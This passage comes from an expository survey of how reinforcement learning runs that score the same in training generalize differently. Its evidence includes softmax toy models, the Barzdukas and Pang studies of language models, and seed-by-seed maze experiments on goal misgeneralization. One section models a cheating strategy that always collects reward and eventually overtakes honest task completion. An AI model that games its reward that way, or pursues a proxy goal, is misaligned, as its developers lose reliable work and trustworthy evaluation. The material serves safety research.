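To see how far this goes, let u_A = exp(−θ_A), and define u_B and u_C the same way. By the chain rule, u_A changes at the rate −u_A p_A p_C. Since u_A p_A = 1/Z, that is −p_C/Z. The same calculation for u_B gives the same rate, so the difference u_B − u_A stays constant throughout training. The ratio of the two probabilities is

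p_A / p_B = u_B / u_A = 1 + (u_B − u_A) / u_A

and it grows as u_A falls.

Suppose A starts at 2 percent, B at 1 percent and C at 97 percent. If the initial logits are the logarithms of these probabilities, then u_A = 50 and u_B = 100, so their constant difference is 50. The three logits' rates of change sum to zero, so the product u_A u_B u_C is also constant. These two constants determine the probabilities at any given return.

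| Return | A | B | C | A:B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 97% | 2:1 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 7.1% | 50% | 6:1 |
| 0.9 | 84.6% | 5.4% | 10% | 16:1 |
| 0.99 | 97.1% | 1.9% | 1% | 50:1 |
| 0.999 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 157:1 |

B's probability rises at first and then falls again, although B pays exactly as much as A.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove the general version for any number of options. The probability of every option with less than the highest reward goes to zero, and among equally rewarded options an initial lead always grows. They leave open whether the leader ends up with all the probability, but it does in the three-action example. As C's probability goes to zero, u_C grows without limit, so u_A has to shrink toward zero to keep the product constant, while u_B can't fall below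 50.

Suppose a second run starts with A at 1 percent and B at 2 percent. By symmetry, its learning curve is identical to the first run's. If both runs stop training at a return of 0.99 and A then stops giving reward, the first run's return drops to about 0.02, and the second's only to 0.97. The average, about 0.5, is far from both returns, as with recipe A in the first section.

### Where the initial lead comes from

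When an agent is trained from scratch, its random initial weights determine which action starts out most likely, so this initial lead depends on the seed. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from one fixed pretrained model, so the initial lead is the same across seeds, and a developer could estimate it by sampling from that model before training.

Even when A and B start level, chance can separate the runs. The equations above use the exact gradient, but a real training program estimates it from a batch of sampled actions. In a 2026 forum post on the effects of initialization, the research group Geodesic simulates this with an update that changes θ_i in proportion to

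n_i × (r_i − r̄)

where n_i is the number of times action i occurs in the batch and r̄ is the batch's average reward. An action that doesn't occur in the batch doesn't move.

Suppose A and B both start at 1.5 percent, with eight samples per batch. About 78 percent of batches contain only C, so every reward equals the average and the policy doesn't change. Of the batches that do contain a success, about 95 percent contain only A's or only B's. If the first such update raises that action's logit by 1, the action becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and the feedback described above widens the gap. In a batch of 1,000, A and B would each appear about 15 times, give or take 4, and their logits would rise by similar amounts. Geodesic's simulated runs behave this way, starting with A and B equally likely and ending with very different mixes of the two. The mixes vary less with larger batches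 and a lower learning rate.

Geodesic also considers rewards that are close but not equal. One strategy completes tasks properly and succeeds on 80 percent of them, while another cheats and always gets the reward. Early on, when the average return is near zero, the proper strategy's logit rises faster as long as it is more than 1.25 times as likely as cheating. Once the return approaches 0.8, the proper strategy has almost no advantage left, but cheating has an advantage of 0.2 and takes over with enough further training. The switch can take a long time because cheating gains at a rate proportional to its small probability. So when rewards differ slightly, the effect of the starting point is temporary, but it may outlast the training run. When training uses sampled batches, even starts that favor the proper strategy sometimes lead to cheating, if the first few batches happen to include it.

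The same mathematics applies when the options are whole patterns of behavior instead of single actions. In the post's last model, the softmax chooses among three patterns. The first usually fails at the task, the second usually succeeds both in training and off-distribution, and the third succeeds as often as the second in training but less often off-distribution. A pattern's reward is the average reward of the actions it produces in training, so the second and third patterns receive equal rewards. Three runs with different initial shares of these two patterns had indistinguishable learning curves, but only the run that began with more of the second pattern did well off-distribution.

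### What the toy model leaves out

The amplification depends on the form of the update. Natural-gradient ascent, a variant that adjusts each step for how strongly the logits affect the probabilities, raises each action's logit at a rate equal to that action's reward. The logits of A and B then rise together, and Barzdukas and colleagues point out that the ratio of their probabilities never changes. A run that starts at 2:1 would reach a return of 0.99 with A at 66 percent and B at 33 percent. The mirror-image run would still differ from it, but much less than without this adjustment.

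Many RL algorithms encourage exploration with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its choices. With this bonus, the best policy gives A and B equal probability, so both runs would reach the same policy with enough training. But a small bonus takes effect late. With an entropy weight of 0.001 and a return of 0.99, the reward pushes A and B apart about 50 times as hard as the bonus pushes them together.

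A neural network also uses the same weights in every situation, rather than a separate logit for each action in each one. A lead for one kind of action in one level can therefore spread to other levels, and an update for one task can undo a lead on another. The toy model has only one situation, so finding out which effect dominates in a real network requires experiments. Geodesic lists other parameterizations, multiple tasks and more than three actions as open extensions, and warns that the toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

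### Too few training levels to know the environment

Policies with equal training returns can also perform differently on new levels when the training levels are a small sample of those the agent will face. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or read a map posted at the entrance. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so training favors the map. But it may misread the maps of new zoos, and if it reads fewer than 95 percent of them correctly, looking through the windows would have been the better policy.

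The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know how to read every map, because the training zoos are consistent with many different rules for reading them. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this by treating each new episode as a random draw from all the environments that fit the training data, without telling the agent which one it got. They call the resulting decision problem an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent sees only part of the situation, and here the unseen part is which environment it is in. If the assumed distribution over environments is right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return on new levels.

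The best policy for the epistemic POMDP can look bad in training. It may take an action that is suboptimal in every environment. For example, looking through the windows is suboptimal in any zoo whose map the robot can read. The policy also generally has to remember what it has tried, since each failure is evidence about which environment it is in.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with a guessing game built from pictures of clothing. The agent guesses a picture's label, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. An agent trained with DQN, a standard RL algorithm, always gave the same label for the same picture, so on a new picture it was either right on the first guess or never right. Two modified agents, one that guessed at random after a first miss and one that worked down its list of likely labels, did better on new pictures, although all three performed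 equally well in training.

Suppose an agent must guess a picture's label until it gets it right, and its training justifies 80 percent confidence in one label and 20 percent in another. If it always guesses the likelier label, it never finishes in a fifth of cases. If it tries the likelier label and then the other, it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory can't keep track of what it has tried, so its best policy is to guess randomly in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, here 2 to 1, which averages 0.8 wrong guesses. The agent knows the label of every training picture, so policies that would handle uncertainty well or badly all score perfectly in training.

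This gives one reason why Keshari's miner agents did much better when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most probable one. But randomness alone isn't a dependable remedy. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a general exploration bonus can do arbitrarily badly, because it adds randomness without regard to what the agent knows. An agent should act decisively in a maze that resembles the training mazes and explore only where the maze is unfamiliar.

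Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for straying from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favors. On Procgen, with 200 training levels and five seeds, LEEP did better on new levels of maze, heist and dodgeball than PPO with an exploration bonus. In bigfish the two had about the same average, but LEEP varied less between seeds. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's return on new levels fell below that of the untrained policy during training, and LEEP avoided this. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude sample of the possible environments.

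Unlike A's lead over B, the habit of repeating a wrong guess appears in every run of the recipe, because an algorithm that assumes full knowledge gives the policy no incentive to learn anything else. Seeds may still affect which new levels a run's policy misjudges.

### Choosing among twenty built-in policies

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model whose competing policies are known in advance. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a label from A to F. They wrote 20 policies, one for every choice of three labels out of six. Each policy answers questions correctly under its own three labels and refuses the rest. They fine-tuned the model on example answers from all 20, so that it behaved like a mixture with no dominant policy. Every answer begins with the policy's name, so they could count how often the model used each one.

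They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, D and F, rewarding only correct answers. The ADF policy, the only one that answers all three, almost completely replaced the others. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E. The questions under every label come from the same source, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

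A simpler version has two policies and two labels, with the same questions under both labels. In all five runs, training on one label raised accuracy on that label from 40 to 63 percent and lowered accuracy on the other from 40 percent to zero. Training on the other label did the reverse. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model went from 46 to 92 percent on the trained label and from 44 percent to zero on the other. The effect also appeared when Barzdukas and colleagues replaced the labels with two different kinds of question.

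In these experiments, one policy earns more reward than the others and the training recipe determines which, so someone who knew the mixture and the training labels could have forecast every run. Ties would be harder to forecast. If the training labels were only A and D, four of the 20 policies would earn the same reward, and the toy model predicts that training would settle on whichever was most likely at the start. Accuracy under B, C, E and F would then depend on which policy that was.

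One of Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments does include two policies that earn equal reward. Its questions carry year labels, and its three policies answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The example answers came from these policies in proportions of roughly 80, 15 and 5 percent. When the model was trained on 2025 questions, the 2025 and 2026 policies were both right every time they knew the answer. The 2026 policy would also have carried over to the next year, but after training the 2025 policy, which was more common at the start, accounted for 81 percent of responses. Its lead over the 2026 policy grew from about 3 to 1 in the example answers to at least 4 to 1. That increase is too small to confirm amplification, because the initial proportions were only approximate.

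These results all rely on policies that the researchers put into the model and tagged with names or other markers. Barzdukas and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and do not claim that ordinary language models contain such neatly separated policies. They also had trouble making the setup more realistic in several ways at once.

### Two training mixes with the same accuracy

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026), the competing strategies arise without anyone building them in. Pang and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model had to find two different inputs that produce that output. For example, the function might return the differences between neighboring digits, and the output might be "22". The model can derive the answer by noting that the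 two digits must differ by 2, which gives 20, 31 and 42, or it can enumerate, guessing whole strings and checking each one.

Pang and Wang trained one version by reinforcement learning only on such functions, in which several inputs lead to the same output. For a second version, half of the training problems used reversible functions, which have exactly one right input for each output. Both versions got 91 to 92 percent on unseen functions of the original kind. On the hardest test, where the input and output differ in length, the results diverged:

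| | Accuracy, run by run | Mean | Share of derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems only | 5.7, 4.1, 6.0% | 5.3% | 48% |
| Half reversible functions | 21.6, 18.3, 25.2% | 21.7% | 93% |

The difference comes mostly from the training mix, which explains more than 90 percent of the variance in these six accuracies by the variance formula from the first section. Each row has three runs with different seeds and freshly sampled data. The seed matters little here, unlike in the toy example, but the in-distribution score is just as uninformative about off-distribution behavior.

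The first version had learned derivation and used it in 85 percent of the ordinary test problems, but in fewer than half of the problems in each of the three hardest tests, where it often guessed until it ran out of space. A classifier reading the model's internal activations could predict which strategy it would use before it wrote any reasoning. For the second version, a classifier could do this only after the model had worked through the function.

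Pang and Wang explain the advantage of reversible functions by showing that, when only a correct final answer is rewarded, policy-gradient training on average credits each reasoning step by how much it raised the chance of success. On a four-digit problem, a guess succeeds one time in 100 if 100 of the 10,000 inputs are valid, and one time in 10,000 if only one is. Derivation narrows the possibilities in both cases, so its advantage over guessing is larger when there is only one answer. In terms of the toy model, reversible functions turn a near-tie in reward between the strategies into a clear difference.

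A shorter limit on reasoning and extra constraints on the answer, two other changes that the argument favors, also led the model to derive its answers more often. Adding more functions of the original kind did not help, so greater variety alone does not explain the improvement. When the share of training problems with reversible functions rose from half to three quarters, the model derived its answers even more often but was less accurate. It made more arithmetic mistakes and sometimes gave too few answers.

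## A thousand maze agents that differ only in their seed

Researchers designed the competing policies in most of the last section's examples, but agents in simple games can acquire competing goals on their own. If every training level has a coin at its right end, an agent earns the same return whether it has learned to collect coins or to run right. When the coin is elsewhere, an agent that learned to run right still acts skillfully but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, which is called goal misgeneralization.

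### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay capable off-distribution but pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen, the agent starts at the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They argue that this is more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

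An agent that runs to the end will also hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained this way still got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, but does not establish how often the agent was aiming for it. Langosco and colleagues estimated accidental pickups by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so seeing the coin had some influence on its behavior.

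They also tested an agent on levels where it could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward to guide training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

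In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, so it could not learn to seek a location instead. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

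Langosco and colleagues say the behavior in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds, but they give no results for individual seeds. If it was consistent, knowing the training recipe would be enough to predict an agent's goal.

### A smaller maze and many more agents

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the yellow-line experiment with more than 1,000 agents. They trained the agents in batches, and agents in the same batch differed only in their seed.

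They began by fixing a flaw in the original test. The program shrinks each 512-by-512 image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20 percent of the time, so some of the preference for the gem may have come from the line being invisible. The two yellow objects also had slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

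Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a 5-by-5 maze, drew the objects in pure colors and removed dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Reaching either object ended the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train many agents. The first agent they trained chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment.

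Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on the maze's usual textured backgrounds. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and its seed determined its initial weights and its training levels. They tested all 100 on the same 1,000 unseen levels. They measured capability by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by the share of levels in which the agent reached a particular object first.

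An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object about 20 percent of the time. They therefore count 80 percent as a full preference. By the same reasoning, 20 percent is a full preference for the other object, and 50 percent is no overall preference. With 1,000 levels per agent, sampling error has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, so any large difference between two agents comes from their training.

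Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, while several equally capable agents had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained capable. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill.

Someone who retrained the agent 100 times and ran only the original test would have concluded that the training procedure nearly always produces a preference for yellow. The differences between seeds became obvious only when the line changed color.

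### Which color channel the agent uses

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the split to how computers store images. A color image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. The table gives the values for objects in pure colors.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
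| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

A yellow line on a black background, where all three color values are zero, stands out equally in the red and green channels. An agent could find the line in every training level using either channel alone and earn the same reward.

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so if it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and seems to prefer color to shape. A green line and a yellow gem look equally bright to it and differ only in shape, so it goes to the line, which matches what it trained on, and seems to prefer shape to color. An agent that uses only the red channel should do the opposite on both tests. Neither agent needs to have learned anything general about color or shape.

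The maze's usual background textures are not equally bright in the three color channels, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe is why the red line gave more uniform results than the green one. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels.

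Some asymmetry remained, because agents that preferred the red line lost some capability and those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest the colors of the maze walls or the agent's own image may be responsible. They also tried grey backgrounds, on which lines of every color show up in all three channels. On these backgrounds, the asymmetry between red and green lines disappeared when agents chose between a line and the yellow gem, but agents lost capability more often.

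The two channels are tied in the same way as the toy model's actions A and B, and the seed determines which gets an early lead. The toy model predicts that training would make one channel dominant, but many of the maze agents seem to use both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the agents only after training, so their experiment cannot show how the split develops.

### What the channels leave unexplained

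If these preferences come from using the green channel, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek made a linear fit between the two preferences across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds and found an R² of 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75.

This leaves 44 percent of the variance unexplained. Knowing how an agent chose between the red and green lines would reduce the typical error in predicting its choice between the gem and the red line by about a third. Sampling error accounts for little of the unexplained variance. Some of it may arise because a straight line is a poor fit for preferences that level off near 20 and 80 percent.

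Some agents don't fit the explanation. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line, which suggests it used the green channel. But it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem, even though only the gem would appear in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek guess that it learned to detect the shape of the line and also favors green, though less strongly.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one channel, so they expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain why. One untested explanation is that an agent's reaction to a goal object in the green channel depends largely on its random initial weights, because no goal object appeared in that channel during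 training. The agents also chose a red line over a blue or green one more than 80 percent of the time, which suggests that they actively avoided the unfamiliar lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the channels from the agents' choices without looking for them inside the networks. Their tests also average over levels, so an agent with a 50 percent preference might be choosing at random or following some unmeasured feature of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found something similar in another simple environment, where agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals and the choice between them was often inexplicable. They propose that subtle features of the environment influence which goal an agent pursues.

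### One-of-a-kind agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek had noticed a few isolated agents in many of their plots, so they trained a larger batch of 512 to look for more. They trained every agent to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, so there were more ways to learn the task. The researchers then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, for a total of 5.6 million episodes. From these they calculated a preference and a capability score for every agent on every pair.

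Some agents behaved in ways that none of the others did. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 navigated worse than a randomly moving agent when both objects were lines of a single pure color, and it strongly favored purple lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek say such outliers occur on a scale of 1 in 500. This figure is rough, because a single case in 512 runs is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. They also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so they were likely to find something. One agent on their list preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were between 45 and 50 percent, and they say this is almost surely a statistical artifact. Agent-439's behavior is too extreme to dismiss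 as an artifact.

A developer who trains one agent this way is unlikely to get Agent-439's particular quirk, but is much more likely to get some quirk that most other runs lack. Leaving out the probable artifact, the list has nine agents from this batch, or about one in 57. Ramanauskas and Şimşek listed the agents they found interesting, so the count depends on their judgment, and testing other pairs of objects would presumably reveal more.

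Finding out whether a recipe can produce an outlier like Agent-439 requires many runs (1,533 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, as calculated earlier) and a test with the right pair of objects. No ordinary test would have included a white gem and a yellow line, because neither appears in training.

### From mazes to larger systems

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether similar outliers exist in frontier AI models and how anyone would know. Their experiment gives some reason for concern, but they list reasons it may not carry over to those models. Real images rarely contain pure colors, so a color channel that is blank for one object and bright for another may be an artifact of the maze. The maze may also be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect more complex agents that work from images to have real preferences for color or shape, even if the maze agents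 do not.

Any parallel with larger systems is therefore unlikely to involve color channels. It is more likely to be the general pattern, in which several cues predict reward equally well in training and the seed determines which of them the agent relies on. Word overlap and grammar played a similar role for the BERT copies in an earlier section. But varied training data usually breaks some of these ties, and runs that start from one pretrained model start out favoring the same cues, as the last section explained. In the maze experiments, the seed changed both the initial weights and the training levels, so we can't tell how much the agents would still vary if they all started from the same weights.

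Ramanauskas and Şimşek say it would be infeasible to repeat their experiment on frontier models. If so, researchers may have to settle the question with smaller models, whose training recipes differ from those of the largest ones.

Their warning about explaining a model's behavior applies even without any frontier outliers. Researchers often study one trained model in detail and then describe what models of that kind do. Someone who studied only Agent-8894 might have concluded that the recipe teaches agents to recognize lines, which poorly describes most of the other agents. A claim that is true of one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) may be false of the next model the same recipe produces.

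Developers have to repeat safety tests after every retraining, just as they have to repeat the external validation of medical classifiers. In the maze, a changed goal would be easy to miss because agents with opposite preferences were equally capable.

### Changing the recipe to settle the choice

When two goals fit the training levels equally well, a developer can add levels that distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues tested this by training CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of levels. A share of just 2 percent greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

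The same kind of change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers instead trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents did better as the region grew, but they still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

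Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if an agent pursuing the substitute goal can score badly there on the intended goal. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always runs to the corner gets the best possible return on every other level, so its average return is at most α below the best. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops at a policy within ε of the best average may stop at this agent.

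For example, suppose 1 percent of levels have the cheese away from the corner, and training reliably gets within 0.02 of the best average return. The corner-running policy is then good enough for training to return it. This policy belongs to F(ε), defined in the first section as the set of models nearly as good as the best, and the seed may determine whether a run ends up with it. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how often.

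Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose a different training objective, based on regret. A policy's regret on a level θ is how far its return V falls short of the best possible return there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An adversary chooses the mix of levels that maximizes the policy's average regret, and training minimizes this worst-case regret. The corner-running policy does badly because the adversary can choose a mix made up entirely of levels with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they were in the original mix. A policy that is optimal on every level has zero regret whatever the adversary chooses. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has an average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. Therefore, if training succeeds, no seed can produce the corner-running policy.

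### How well regret training worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games, varying α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the first game, the cheese is usually in a corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the agent may learn to look for the dish. In the third, the agent earns reward for opening chests with keys, but because chests usually outnumber keys, it may learn to collect keys for their own sake. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random, produced the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough to avoid the wrong goal.

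The regret methods keep a collection of levels on which the agent's regret seems high and train on those repeatedly. In the corner game, all of them produced agents with the right goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer. The most successful method also made edited copies of these levels and computed the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

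Regret can be calculated exactly in a small maze but rarely elsewhere, so developers would have to estimate it. A simple estimate is the highest return the agent has ever had on a level minus its current average there. In the key game, this failed because agents seldom got a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret on those levels was too low and the method passed over them. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

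Training longer helped less. In the dish game, when 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret methods achieved in 200 million.

How the developer encodes the game for the agent also matters. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When they used one channel for each, all the methods were somewhat robust to learning the wrong goal, even when levels that distinguish the two goals were rare. The six-channel encoding is the same in every run, so it pushes them all toward the same mistake. In the yellow-line maze, the encoding made two options equally good for the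 agents, and the seed determined which one they learned.

None of these studies reports how many individual runs ended up with the wrong goal, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to trust a single run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give averages over seeds with standard errors, and their maps of the cheese positions that an agent handles come from the first of eight seeds. If the average return near the threshold is half the maximum, all eight agents might succeed on half the levels, or four might always succeed and four never. The standard error gives some indication, since it would be near zero in the first case and about 0.19 of the maximum in the second, but it does not show which runs failed or how.

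The remedies also require levels that distinguish the goals, with a reliable reward on them. When training included no such levels, the regret methods worked only if they could create them by editing other levels. *CoinRun* describes another approach, in which an agent keeps learning on the new levels without any reward there, but this still requires access to those levels.

Each remedy also resolves only the ambiguities that the training levels cover. Adding mazes in which a red line gives reward and a yellow gem does not would presumably make the yellow-line agents choose the red line. It might not change whatever led Agent-439 to a white gem, because nobody would have thought to include a white gem in the mazes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses agents from more than 100 training pipelines to study whether a developer could instead forecast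 an agent's goals from its training history.

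## Predicting a maze agent's preferences from its training history

The maze agents in the last section shared a few recipes and differed mainly in their seeds. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young instead varied the recipe and trained one agent per recipe. They then tried to predict, from each agent's training history alone, which objects it would go for in situations it had never trained on.

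The mazes have 8 by 8 cells, roughly a fifth of them walls, and the agent sees each maze as an image of 128 by 128 pixels. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal object and loses 0.1 for every other step. The goal keeps one color and one shape throughout each training stage of 3 million steps. Three colors (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) make 12 possible goals.

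Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a second goal, covering all the red and black goals. They left out blue second goals because red and blue are interchangeable, each occupying one color channel. This gave 108 agents. They trained another 190 with a distractor in the maze, an object that earns no reward, bringing the total to 298.

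The 24 test objects formed 276 pairs and included a new color (green) and two new shapes (circle and hollow diamond). Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes across all agents. Brown and Young recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. In 210 of the 276 pairs, at least one object has a color or shape that no agent ever had as its goal.

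### Whether an agent's choices are consistent

Training never shows an agent two rewarding objects, so nothing forces its choices between them to make sense together. Brown and Young tested whether they do by giving each object a score s for each agent and assuming that the agent picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Under this rule, odds multiply, so an agent that picks A over B three times in four and B over C three times in four must pick A over C nine times in ten. No set of scores can fit an agent with circular preferences.

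They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This excludes near-ties, where the agent's choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

The test uses some of an agent's choices to predict its others, so it measures consistency, not whether anyone could have predicted the choices from the training recipe. An agent that sees only the green channel would pass because it would rank objects by how clearly they show up in green, and an agent that sees only the red channel would pass with a different ranking. Retraining with a new seed could therefore change the ranking completely and still produce a consistent agent.

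### What the preferences have in common

Brown and Young measured how much an agent values a feature, such as redness, by averaging the scores of all objects that have it. Some features were more salient than others, meaning that agents learned to prefer them more readily from the same training. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than color. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, the color of the maze walls, was the least.

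Early goals also persist. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although its second stage rewarded neither. Brown and Young found that, on average, two-stage agents preferred a feature of their first goal more strongly than did agents whose first goal lacked it.

When the two goals share a feature, the agent comes to value that feature more and learns less about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. Order therefore matters for goals that share a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order for goals that don't. The learning curves suggest that the agent learns less about the new feature because it already pursues the new goal. Return often drops when the goal changes, but it doesn't for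 some sequences with a shared feature. Psychologists call the same effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

### Latent policy gradients

The forecasting method, which Brown and Young call latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It starts by describing an object as a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colors and six shapes, with a 1 for the features the object has and a 0 for the rest. The ten latent numbers, w, stand for what the agent has learned so far. A 10-by-10 matrix S, the same for all agents, translates them into the value of an object:

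v = φ · Sw

An object's value is thus the value of its color plus the value of its shape. The rule from values to choices is a softmax, as in the three-action example earlier, with a value of 0 for reaching neither object. An agent facing objects a and b reaches a first with probability

exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

Next comes the simulated training. With a single goal in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = exp(v) / (exp(v) + 1), and the simulation adjusts w by gradient ascent to raise

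J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here h is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal or not, and τ sets how much it counts. Without the entropy term, training would raise the goal's value forever. With it, the gradient is

(1 − τv) p (1 − p) Sᵀφ

which becomes zero when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the simulated agent stops learning at a value of 1.43, where it reaches the goal about 81 percent of the time. For an agent with two goals, the simulation runs 100 steps on the first goal, keeps the resulting w, and runs 100 more on the second.

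If a stage runs until learning stops, there is a formula for the result. Write K for the matrix SSᵀ and v for the goal's value when the stage begins. The value of each feature f then changes by

(1/τ − v) × (Kφ)_f / (φ · Kφ)

The first factor is the shortfall, which is how much the goal's value must still rise. The rest of the formula divides that rise among the features. The diagonal entries of K measure how quickly the agent learns each feature: 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. The off-diagonal entries describe confusion between features, where training on one raises or lowers the value of another.

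The table applies the formula to red crosses and red diamonds, using the fitted τ and K. For simplicity, every feature starts at zero, whereas the fitted model starts agents with a slight aversion to all objects.

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
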